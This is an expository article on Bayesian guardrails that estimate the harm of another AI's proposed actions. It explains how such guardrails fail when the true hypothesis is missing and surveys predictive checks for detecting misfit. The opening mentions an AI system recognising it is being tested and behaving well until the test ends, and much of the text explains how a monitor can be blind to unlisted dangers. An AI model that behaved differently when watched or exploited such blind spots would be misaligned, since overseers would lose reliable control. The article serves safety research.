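# Posterior predictive checks and other misfit alarms for hypotheses a Bayesian guardrail has left out

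## What does a Bayesian guardrail do, and why can it miss a danger it never considered?

A Bayesian guardrail is a program that estimates the probability of harm from each action another AI system proposes, and approves or refuses the action accordingly. The estimate comes from Bayesian inference, a branch of statistics that weighs rival hypotheses about the world by how well each accounts for past data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers have published a mathematical design for such a program. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, that conditions after release may differ from those of the test, and that an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. A guardrail would instead judge every action when the system proposes it.

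The guardrail's weak point is its set of hypotheses. If the correct one is missing, the guardrail can do the calculation without error and still confidently approve something dangerous.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Here, a hypothesis is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise. For example, we might consider three hypotheses about the pressure alerts raised by a chemical plant's sensors. Under all three, alerts arrive independently, but the average rate is 1, 2 or 3 a day depending on the hypothesis. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, then gives the probability of any number of alerts under each hypothesis.

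Before seeing data, the analyst assigns each hypothesis a probability, its *prior*. With no reason to favour any of them, each gets one third. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually arrived. Suppose the first day brings two alerts. The likelihoods are 0.184 for a rate of 1 a day, 0.271 for 2 and 0.224 for 3. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

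$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)}$$

Here $i$ labels a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, $P(i)$ is the prior and $P_i(D)$ is the likelihood. The result, $P(i \mid D)$, is the *posterior*. It is 27%, 40% and 33% for the three rates, so one day of alerts barely distinguishes them.

The denominator is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, an introductory survey, also describe it as the prior predictive distribution, because it gives a probability to every possible data set before any has arrived. Its counterpart after the data is the *posterior predictive distribution*, which forecasts a new observation $y$ by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior:

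$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_i P(i \mid D)\,P_i(y)$$

For the plant, the chance of no alerts tomorrow is 37% at a rate of 1 a day, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3. The weighted average is 17%.

### The guardrail and its bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use this machinery to build a guardrail. (The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.) They treat harm as an event $H$ that either happens or does not, and they require every hypothesis to give a probability of $H$ for each action in each context. For instance, a hypothesis might predict the state of the plant after an action, and a separate specification might list the harmful states.

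A simple guardrail would average these harm probabilities over the posterior and block any action whose average exceeds a threshold $C$. But the average can be low even when one hypothesis gives a high probability of harm. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior of 5% gives an action a 90% chance of harm, and all the others give it none. The average is 4.5%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% allows the action. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority can outvote that member, but if the committee acts on its most pessimistic estimate, it cannot understate the risk.

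Hence their cautious rule: refuse an action if *any* sufficiently probable hypothesis gives it a harm probability above $C$. To say what "sufficiently probable" means, they rank the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest and write $i^n$ for the one in $n$-th place. A hypothesis belongs to the *credible set* if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it:

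$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i^m \mid D) \Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the set contains only the most probable hypothesis. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the set expands to include less probable hypotheses, and the guardrail becomes more cautious.

Their main guarantee, Proposition 4.5, concerns the true hypothesis $i^*$, the one that really generates the data. Choose a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action $x$,

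$$P(H \mid D, i^*, x) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(H \mid D, i, x)$$

The true probability of harm is at most the highest estimate in the credible set, so it is below the threshold for any action that passes the test.

The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from $i^*$, the reciprocal of its posterior, $1/P(i^* \mid D)$, does not rise on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The posterior of the true hypothesis therefore never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\alpha$ is below that bound, the true hypothesis stays in the credible set, so the maximum harm probability over the set is at least the one the true hypothesis assigns. The proof does not require the observations to be independent, which matters because an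 agent's own actions keep changing what it observes.

The proposition requires $P(i^*) > 0$. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one third and $\delta$ is 5%, any $\alpha$ below about 1.7% is small enough. With a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005, and the credible set may become so large that nearly every action counts as too dangerous under some hypothesis in it. In the paper's small simulation, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost all actions. With a prior of zero, $\alpha$ would have to be negative, so the proposition covers no guardrail. An engineer cannot read $P(i^*)$ off the system without knowing which hypothesis is true.

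Researchers call this condition *realizability*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that without realizability a Bayesian reasoner can still have bounded losses as a predictor, but the known proofs that it *acts* well no longer apply. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay on the harm bound, argues that verifying realizability in an open-ended setting would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The essay adds that when realizability fails, the bound gives no guarantee, not even a weaker one.

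That is right about the theorem, but the guardrail may still refuse a dangerous action if a false hypothesis in the credible set gives that action a high harm probability. This would be luck, and nobody has estimated how likely it is. A newer paper from Bengio's group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also leaves the gap open. It describes a system that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of abstaining. The paper states that the posterior itself can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that whether it accounts for the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

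### Why the posterior gives no warning

The posterior may not look odd even when the true hypothesis is absent. In the plant example, with the same three hypotheses and equal priors, suppose 27 alerts arrive in the first three days. That is 9 a day, three times the highest rate on the list. The expected totals over three days are 3, 6 and 9, and the calculation goes as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability of exactly 27 alerts | Posterior |
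|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 0.000000000000000035 | about 0.000000005% |
| 2 a day | 0.00000000023 | 0.04% |
| 3 a day | 0.00000066 | 99.96% |

All three hypotheses make the data extremely improbable, yet the posterior puts 99.96% on "3 a day". It was far less decisive after an ordinary day with two alerts. An operator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the question was settled.

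The cause is the division in Bayes' theorem. If all three likelihoods are multiplied by the same number, however small, that number cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Only the ratios between hypotheses remain, and 27 alerts are about 2,800 times as probable at 3 a day as at 2 a day. Because the posterior must add up to one, the listed hypotheses share all the probability, and the least bad one gets nearly all of it. The marginal likelihood retains the absolute scale, but the posterior does not. A tiny marginal likelihood proves little on its own, since any particular large data set is improbable even under the true hypothesis.

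Suppose the AI system proposes to raise the reactor's output. The three hypotheses put the probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, but at the real rate of 9 alerts a day it would be 20%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail approves the action. Making the guardrail more cautious by lowering $\alpha$ does not help, because even with all three hypotheses in the credible set, the worst estimate is 0.5%. The forecasts are also too low. The posterior predictive distribution puts the chance of nine or more alerts tomorrow at about 0.4%, when the real chance is 54%.

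If the analyst had given the correct rate, 9 alerts a day, a prior of even one in a thousand, its posterior would now be 99.7% and the guardrail would refuse. At that rate, the probability of exactly 27 alerts in three days is 7.7%, more than 100,000 times the probability at 3 a day. Bayesian updating can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts with a small prior, but it cannot add a hypothesis the analyst left out.

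The analyst could add a fourth entry, "none of the above", but the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that this is more than a small technical repair. To update the probability of a catch-all, the analyst must state how probable it makes the data, and the answer can shift the posterior substantially. For the plant, someone would have to decide how probable 27 alerts are under "some other process", and a guardrail would also need that entry's probability of harm for every action. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that a reasoner whose prior excludes the truth will still expect to converge on it. Theorems on Bayesian learning show that the posterior will converge on the truth with prior probability one, and this reasoner gives zero prior probability to the data on which it would fail to converge.

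### What more data do to a wrong set of hypotheses

Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when it does not contain the distribution that generated the data. He writes that in models with a finite number of parameters, the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, provided the prior has not ruled out the truth, but that more data generally do not fix misspecification.

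When every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior tends to concentrate near those closest to the truth. Statisticians measure closeness by *relative entropy*, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true distribution $q$, of $\log\,(q/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the same data. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that, for independent observations and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) where the usual assumption about the prior is not enough to guarantee this.

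According to Gelman and Shalizi, the posterior of a hypothesis after $n$ observations is typically roughly proportional to its prior times $e^{-n(d-d^*)}$, where $d$ is its relative entropy per observation and $d^*$ is the lowest value among the available hypotheses. For the plant, with natural logarithms, $d$ is 3.89 per day for the rate of 3, 6.54 for the rate of 2 and 11.78 for the rate of 1. Only the differences enter the exponent, so the posterior depends on the gap of 2.65 between the two best candidates and not on the better one's distance of 3.89 from the truth. Three days give odds of about 2,800 to 1 in favour of "3 a day". Thirty days at the same observed rate would raise the odds above $10^{34}$ to 1 without making the hypothesis any more accurate.

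Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, their convergence result still holds if one replaces the true hypothesis with the set of hypotheses closest to it in relative entropy. The harm bound may then fail, because a hypothesis that is closest in how it predicts the observations need not assign a new action a harm probability close to the true one.

When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior becomes erratic. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) toss a fair coin and compare two false hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% and that it is 60%. The data contain no information in favour of either, so a sensible posterior would stay near one half. Yet the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets after a thousand tosses, and in 0.9% after a million. In the rest, one hypothesis gets a probability above 99%, and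 each is favoured half the time. The problem can persist even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth. If the choice is between 42% and 60%, the posterior will eventually favour 42%, but after a thousand tosses it still gives 60% a probability above 99% in almost 15% of data sets. Yang and Zhu suspect the same mechanism in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian programs assign a probability of 100% to so many branches of evolutionary trees that researchers commonly report only the exceptions.

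Remark B.1 of the guardrail paper follows a single sequence of tosses instead of many data sets. The coin is again fair, the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of zero, and two opposite biases, $p$ and $1-p$, share the prior equally. Each head adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between them and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk without drift, which reaches arbitrarily high and low values infinitely often. The posterior of each hypothesis therefore keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If only one of the two biases made an action dangerous, that hypothesis would keep dropping out of the credible set and coming back, and the guardrail would alternate for ever between approving the action and refusing it. The posterior can behave worse in larger models. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*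 (2014), recall a classification problem in which the posterior permanently keeps most of its mass on bad hypotheses, though which one it favours keeps changing.

A guardrail can also miss a hypothesis that its prior includes. A practical guardrail could not add up the posterior over every possible account of the world, so it would rely on a *sampler*, an algorithm (often a trained neural network) that draws hypotheses approximately in proportion to their posterior probability. A better search could find a hypothesis the sampler missed, because its posterior is positive, but no amount of computing can recover one the prior excludes, because its posterior is zero. Bengio and colleagues note that the credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. This is plausible because a sampler can be accurate about nearly all of the probability and still overlook the one improbable hypothesis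 that would have led the guardrail to reject the action. Whether the prior or the sampler leaves that hypothesis out, the guardrail approves the action and its own numbers show no sign of a problem.

Anyone who read the plant's log would see at once that nine alerts a day do not fit a rate of three. The data contained this evidence of trouble, but the posterior discards it. Can a program detect such misfit on its own before it approves the action?

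## How can a model be tested without a rival to compare it with?

The plant's operator can spot the misfit without a fourth hypothesis, just by knowing what a rate of 3 a day would normally produce. In 1980 the statistician George Box made this kind of reasoning a formal part of Bayesian analysis.

### Estimation and criticism

Call the whole list of hypotheses, together with their priors, the *model*, and let $\theta$ stand for any one hypothesis (for the plant, an alert rate). Before any data arrive, the model gives a joint probability to every pair of a hypothesis $\theta$ and a data set $y$. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, split this joint probability into two factors:

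$$p(y,\theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\;p(y)$$

Box used the factor $p(\theta \mid y)$, the posterior, for *estimation*, or working out which hypotheses are more probable if the model is adequate. He used the factor $p(y)$, the marginal likelihood, for *criticism*, or asking whether the model is adequate.

Two years later, Box (1982) wrote that Bayesian inference completely solves the problem of estimation and can help to judge the relative plausibility of several models. But its conclusions always depend on an assumed model, so the most essential part of model criticism needs a different justification, based on how often the model would produce data like those observed. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) wrote that an analyst should draw conclusions from the posterior only after checks on the predicted data have failed to discredit the model. A guardrail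 that followed this advice would run its checks before it used any estimate of harm.

Since a tiny $p(y)$ proves little on its own, we need to know whether the data are unusual *compared with the data sets the model tends to produce*. A *predictive check* makes this comparison through a discrepancy statistic $T$, a number computed from the data, such as the total count of alerts. In Box's version, the *prior predictive check*, the analyst draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ from it, computes $T$, and repeats this many times. The *p-value* is the probability that simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data:

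$$p_{\text{prior}} = \sum_i P(i)\,P_i\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y)\big)$$

At the plant, the chance of 27 or more alerts in total is about one in a million if the rate is 3 alerts a day, three in ten billion if it is 2, and practically zero if it is 1. Each rate has a prior probability of one third, so the p-value is the average of these chances, about one in three million.

This check's weakness is that it depends on the prior. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) gives an example with 100 measurements from a bell curve of known width and unknown centre. The prior spreads the centre evenly between −100,000 and 100,000 to express almost no knowledge of it. The measurements average 5.1 and the largest is 8.1, which is unremarkable given that average. Under the prior, however, the largest value would typically run to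 tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks far too small and the model fails the check. Yet the vague prior did no damage, because the data fixed the centre precisely. *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (Little, 2011) makes the same criticism.

Evans (2007), in *Comment*, also objects on logical grounds to testing the data against the average over the prior. Such a test checks the claim that the true hypothesis was drawn at random from the prior, which nobody makes when the prior expresses someone's beliefs. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, would prefer Box's version in the relatively rare cases where the prior does describe how the true hypothesis arose.

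### Simulating from the posterior

The usual alternative simulates data from hypotheses that the observed data have already made probable. Guttman suggested the idea in 1967, Rubin gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984, and Meng developed a similar method in 1994 for testing values within a model. Gelman and colleagues then extended it to statistics that depend on the hypothesis as well as the data. They imagine repeating the experiment tomorrow with the same unknown $\theta$ that produced today's data, whereas Box's check draws a new $\theta$ for the repeat.

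The *posterior predictive check* runs as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta_j$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set $y^{\text{rep}}_j$, of the same size as the real one, as if $\theta_j$ were true.
3. Compute the discrepancy $D$ between $\theta_j$ and the real data, and between $\theta_j$ and the simulated data.
4. Repeat $J$ times, and count how often the simulated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

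The proportion estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

$$p_{\text{post}} = \Pr\big(D(y^{\text{rep}},\theta) \ge D(y,\theta) \mid y\big) \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\big\{D(y^{\text{rep}}_j,\theta_j) \ge D(y,\theta_j)\big\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. $D$ may be a statistic of the data alone, such as the total, or it may measure the data's distance from the hypothesis, for instance by summing the squared differences between the daily counts and the rate $\theta_j$. The check takes little extra computation, because a Bayesian program that works by simulation already draws hypotheses from the posterior, and the same simulated data sets can be used for any number of discrepancies.

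At the plant, the posterior gives "3 a day" a probability of 99.96%, so nearly every simulated record comes from that rate. The p-value for the total is about one in a million. An unremarkable total of 8 alerts in three days would have given a p-value of 48%, or 31% with Box's check.

An analyst who ran only a thousand simulations would almost certainly see no total as high as 27 and could conclude only that the p-value was below roughly 0.3%. When the statistic has a known distribution, as here, Gelman and colleagues recommend averaging the exact tail probabilities over the draws instead. They also advise plotting the real discrepancy against the simulated ones, since a plot shows how large the misfit is and a p-value does not. (How often such p-values mislead is a subject of its own, because the posterior has already adapted to the data it is helping to test.)

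### Surprising under every hypothesis, or only under the favoured ones

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two causes of a low p-value. The first is that the data are surprising under every hypothesis in the model, so either something rare has happened or the model is wrong. More data will not fix a wrong model. The second is that some hypothesis explains the data well but the prior gave it little weight. Evans and Moshonov call this *prior-data conflict*, and enough data will overcome it.

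A prior can conflict with the data even when the list of hypotheses includes the true one. In one example with ten trials, the hypotheses cover every chance of success from 0 to 1, but the prior concentrates on low chances, with an average of 20%. The true chance is 90%, and nine of the trials succeed. The prior predictive probability of a result at least this unlikely is 0.000117. After the ten trials, updating has raised the estimated chance of success to only 40%, but 900 successes in 1,000 trials would raise it to 88%.

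The same contrast appears at the plant if the analyst adds the correct rate, 9 a day, with a prior of one in a thousand.

| Chance of 27 or more alerts in three days | Rates 1, 2 and 3 | Rates 1, 2, 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 1,900 |
| Posterior predictive | 1 in a million | 52% |
| Under the listed rate that makes it most probable | 1 in a million | 53% |

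Box's check gives a low figure in both columns. In the right-hand column the alarm would be needless, because the posterior has already moved to 9 a day and the guardrail blocks any increase in the reactor's output. A guardrail needs a warning when the data are surprising under every hypothesis it includes, because this indicates that the posterior has no good hypothesis to move to. Prior-data conflict is less serious, although it can still lead to wrong conclusions until enough data have arrived.

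Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the model first and the prior only if the model passes. Evans gives this order a mathematical form by splitting Box's factor $p(y)$ again. Let $T$ now be a summary of the data that contains everything they reveal about $\theta$. In the simplest case,

$$p(y,\theta) = p(y \mid T)\;p(T)\;p(\theta \mid y)$$

Evans checks the model with the factor $p(y \mid T)$, which is the same under every hypothesis, checks the prior with $p(T)$, and uses the posterior for inference.

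This scheme can misclassify misfit on a short list of hypotheses like the plant's. The summary $T$ there is the total number of alerts. Given the total, all three hypotheses make each alert equally likely to fall on any of the three days, so an even split such as 9, 9 and 9 passes the model check. The excess shows up only in $p(T)$, so the scheme would classify it as prior-data conflict. But more data cannot resolve the conflict, because the prior on 9 a day is zero. A guardrail with a finite list is safer using the verbal definition, which means computing how surprising the data are under each hypothesis and raising the alarm if they are surprising under all of them. The posterior predictive check gives nearly the same answer here because the posterior has moved to the listed rate that fits best.

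### The objection that only a rival can defeat a hypothesis

Many Bayesians reject testing a model without a rival on principle. In a comment alongside the paper by Gelman and colleagues, Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman trace the orthodox position to the idea that all inferences are gambles, and that the best gamble is determined by expected values under one's current beliefs. Apart from a few special cases, nobody has derived a role for tail probabilities from that principle. In a 1995 textbook that Gelman and Shalizi quote, Mark Schervish writes that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework".

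Schervish argues that if the list contains every hypothesis the analyst is willing to consider, rejecting the whole list means giving up on probability models altogether. If the analyst would consider other hypotheses, they belong on the list, and the analyst can use Bayes' theorem to weigh them against the rest.

The dilemma leaves out the plant's operator, who readily believes that something off the list is happening but cannot yet specify what it is. Gelman and Shalizi think this is the normal situation, because nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. They compare it to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer must supervise an employee whose interests differ. The Bayesian program is the agent, and it works as if one of the listed hypotheses were certainly true. The statistician is the principal, who does not believe this and supervises the program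 by checking the model. On this view, model checking is not part of Bayesian updating and does not need to be justified by it.

They offer their own research as evidence that models get replaced this way. In a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague began with the usual assumption that redistricting shifts partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that this assumption did not fit, because bias before an election year predicted bias afterwards much more strongly where nobody had redrawn the districts. They had not specified an alternative model when they saw this. The model they then built reversed the study's emphasis, because it showed that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias rather than helping either party.

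Gelman and colleagues report a similar case from brain imaging, where a ring of detectors counts gamma rays in 22,464 bins. If the counts varied as the model assumed, a standard measure of total misfit should have been at most about 23,000. It was about 30,000 even for the best-fitting image. They rejected the model and only then listed possible causes, including errors in how the detectors were described and counts that were not independent.

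A strict Bayesian can answer that there was always a rival, if only a vague one. David Draper, another commentator on the paper, argues that every choice of discrepancy implies an alternative. He suggests that Gelman, Meng and Stern looked at deaths at age 64 in a set of insurance records because they suspected that mortality among the policyholders did not rise steadily with age. Gelman and his colleagues concede that they had implicit alternatives in mind, but reply that it is often impossible to turn an alternative like "not steadily rising" into a hypothesis with a likelihood.

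In the plant example, suppose a strict Bayesian adds one broad rival, "some constant rate between 0 and 20 a day, all equally likely". Under this rival, a total of exactly 27 has a probability of 1.7%, about 76,000 times the figure for the original list. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the rival's posterior is almost 99%. So the strict method can raise the alarm too, and Kass and Wasserman describe systematic ways of building such flexible rivals.

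Suppose instead that the three days bring 0, 0 and 9 alerts. The total of 9 is just what "3 a day" predicts, and the broad rival loses to the original list by about four to one. A posterior predictive check on the total also passes, at 40%, but a check on the largest daily count gives 0.8%, which would at least make an operator look for bursts. Draper is therefore right that the check works only if someone thinks of a suitable statistic. But Gelman and his co-authors can fairly claim that choosing a statistic takes less foresight than specifying a hypothesis. An operator can check the largest count without having to say how probable a burst is or how much harm it would make likely.

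### The objection to counting data that never occurred

A p-value adds up the probabilities of 27, 28, 29 and more alerts, although only 27 occurred. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought this absurd, since we may reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict results that did not happen.

The objection makes little difference at the plant, because under "3 a day" the probability of exactly 27 alerts, the number that occurred, makes up about two thirds of the tail probability. Draper proposes avoiding tails by dividing the probability of the most likely result by that of the actual one. At the plant this ratio is about 200,000 to 1, which is as strong a sign of misfit as the tail probability.

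The choice between a tail probability and a ratio matters more when the misfit is milder. When Draper set aside the deaths at age 63 in the insurance records and predicted them from the other ages, the tail probability was 1 in 204 but the ratio was only 27 to 1. An operator who reads a tail probability as the strength of the evidence will tend to overrate a moderate misfit. Jeffreys sometimes used tail probabilities himself. Gelman and colleagues cite a passage on an astronomical constant where he found a result beyond the 2% point and called it "enough to arouse suspicion".

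### What follows from a failed check

Jeffreys had a more practical worry. He wrote that a modern significance test, applied at any date in the history of the law of gravitation, would have rejected all the available laws and left astronomers with none. Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery, also commenting on the 1996 paper, conclude that analysts should rarely reject a model outright until they have a better one, because decisions have to rest on the best model available. Gelman and colleagues disagree, arguing that a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale.

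The right comparison depends on whether refusal is possible. An astronomer who must predict an eclipse needs some law of gravitation, but a guardrail can abstain. Bruce Hill, another commentator, similarly concludes that data showing a serious defect in the model would favour delaying a space shuttle launch.

Hill also warns that a p-value can serve only as a preliminary diagnostic for such a decision, because the decision depends on the chance of success under the plausible alternatives. The check at the plant discredits "3 a day", but it doesn't show that the true probability of harm is 20%, or even that it is above the threshold. A guardrail also can't simply refuse whenever a check fails. Gelman and Shalizi regard all their models as false from the start and expect any of them to fail a check given enough data, so a guardrail with that rule would eventually refuse everything.

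## How often do predictive checks raise false alarms or stay silent?

Designers of a guardrail that acts on a predictive check need to know the check's false-alarm rate and its power. The false-alarm rate is how often the check signals misfit when the model contains the true hypothesis, and *power* is how often it signals misfit when the model is wrong. Statisticians call a check *calibrated* if its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever the model is correct, because a threshold of 1% then produces false alarms in 1% of data sets.

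Posterior predictive p-values usually fail this requirement. They tend to cluster around one half, so false alarms are rarer than the threshold suggests, but the check also misses real misfit.

### Using the same data twice

Posterior predictive checks can miss misfit because the analyst uses the same data to find the posterior and to test it. This did no harm at the chemical plant, because the list of rates stopped at 3 a day and the posterior could not shift above that to match the data. Suppose the model instead includes every constant rate from 0 to 20 alerts a day, all equally probable at the start. After 27 alerts in three days, the posterior centres near 9 a day, and the posterior predictive p-value for the total is 55%. Any total from 10 to 40 would have given a p-value between 54% and 59%. The p-value would still be 55% if all 27 alerts had come on one day, which no constant rate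 can plausibly explain.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through the same failure for a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an unknown centre. The prior for the centre is another bell curve, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the analyst checks the model by the mean $\bar y$ of $n$ measurements, the p-value is

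$$p_{\text{post}} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\rho)(\bar y-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\sigma^2/n}}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the data in the posterior. As $n$ grows, $\rho$ approaches 1. The numerator then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the denominator only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the p-value approaches one half. Take $\sigma = 1$, 100 measurements, and a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Even a mean of 50, five prior standard deviations out, gives a p-value of 48.6%.

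The formula measures only how close the posterior's centre is to the sample mean, and the two are close whether or not the measurements follow a bell curve. The p-value still tends to one half when Moran and colleagues replace the data with draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that sample averages never converge.

Hjort and colleagues prove that this clustering occurs in a broad class of correct models when the discrepancy measures the distance between a hypothesis and the best-fitting one. The p-value then converges to one half as data accumulate. They conclude that a p-value of 28% may be extremely surprising in one model while 6% is unremarkable in another. Their example is Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, made in 1882. A well-known textbook reports a p-value of 26% for asymmetry in the middle of these data and attributes the asymmetry to chance.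 Hjort and colleagues recompute the p-value as 20.8% and object that nobody can judge either number without knowing how such p-values are distributed.

### What the critics established, and a defence

*P Values for Composite Null Models*, published in 2000, showed that posterior predictive p-values are not uniform when the model is correct. Hjort and colleagues recall an example from Bayarri and Berger, who wrote the paper, in which the p-value was 40.9% although the data clashed seriously with the model. Bayarri and Berger proposed removing the chosen statistic's information from the posterior before simulating from it. This *partial predictive check* is calibrated in large samples. According to Moran and colleagues, it can be difficult to compute and must be recomputed for every statistic. If the statistic contains all the information in the data about the hypotheses, only the prior is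 left and the method becomes Box's check.

*Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, shows that the p-value's distribution in large samples depends on how closely the statistic tracks the estimate of the unknown quantity. If the two are perfectly correlated, the p-value goes to one half whether the model is right or wrong. If they are independent, the p-value is uniform under a correct model. In a complicated model, an analyst often cannot tell how strong the association is.

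Covington and Miller (2025) acknowledge in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, citing a 2023 blog post by Andrew Gelman, that not everyone thinks a p-value must be uniform. On the descriptive reading, the p-value only measures how often a repeat of the experiment would show a larger discrepancy. The 48.6% above is then the right answer, because the fitted model does reproduce the mean. This is a reasonable defence for an analyst who considers each plot, but it does not help a program that must refuse an action whenever a number falls below a fixed threshold, because the program's designer has to know how often that will happen.

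### Rescaling the p-value

Hjort and colleagues (2005, reissued as a preprint in May 2026) keep the ordinary check but recalibrate its p-value. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a complete data set from it, and calculates the posterior predictive p-value for that data set. After many repetitions, the calibrated p-value is the fraction of simulated p-values that are no larger than the p-value from the real data. If the prior and the model are correct, the calibrated p-value is uniformly distributed by construction.

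The method requires a simulation inside a simulation. With a thousand data sets and a thousand draws for each, the analyst computes a million pairs of discrepancies, and must also compute a thousand extra posteriors unless a formula is available.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. For the bell curve checked by its mean, the exact calibrated p-value is Box's prior predictive p-value. In the example with a mean of 50, rescaling changes the p-value from 48.6% to about one in 3.5 million. That small value reflects only prior-data conflict, which the 100 measurements have already overcome.

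Moran and colleagues object that rescaling cannot create power. Ranking any number among its simulated values makes it uniform, but if the number does not respond to a fault, neither does its rank. In their bell-curve example, the method of Hjort and colleagues and a similar one from Robins and his co-authors give uniform p-values for normal and Cauchy data alike. (Their derivation lets the sample grow until only simulation noise distinguishes one p-value from another, which is why the conflict with the prior disappears too.)

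### Holding some data back

A *holdout predictive check* avoids the double use altogether. The analyst splits the data into two parts, finds the posterior from the first, simulates from that posterior, and compares the simulations with the second part:

$$p_{\text{hold}} = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}},y^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is correct, the observations are independent and the statistic is approximately normal. The check also detects the misfit in the Cauchy data. Under the bell-curve model, the means of the two halves should differ by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is now the size of each half, but the typical gap between two Cauchy means does not shrink as $n$ grows. With $\sigma=1$, a vague prior, a 5% threshold and 100 measurements in each half, the check raises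 an alarm about 91% of the time.

One experiment used a factor model, which explains many measured features by a few hidden ones. Each simulated data set had 1,000 observations, six features and two hidden factors. Some of the relationships were curved, but the model allows only straight lines. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%. In another comparison, where the model was correct, the holdout p-values were not perfectly uniform but avoided the clustering around one half.

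Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently arrived at the same method and found a limit to its power. If the model gets the average value of the statistic right but its variability wrong, then as the data grow, the chance of an alarm at a two-sided 5% threshold levels off at $2\Phi(-1.96/\rho)$, where $\rho$ now depends on how the real variability compares with the model's.

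One remedy, the *divided* check, splits the data into many groups, runs a holdout check within each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. The p-values pile up near 0 and 1 if the data vary more than the model predicts, and near one half if the data vary less. Either pattern is evidence of misfit.

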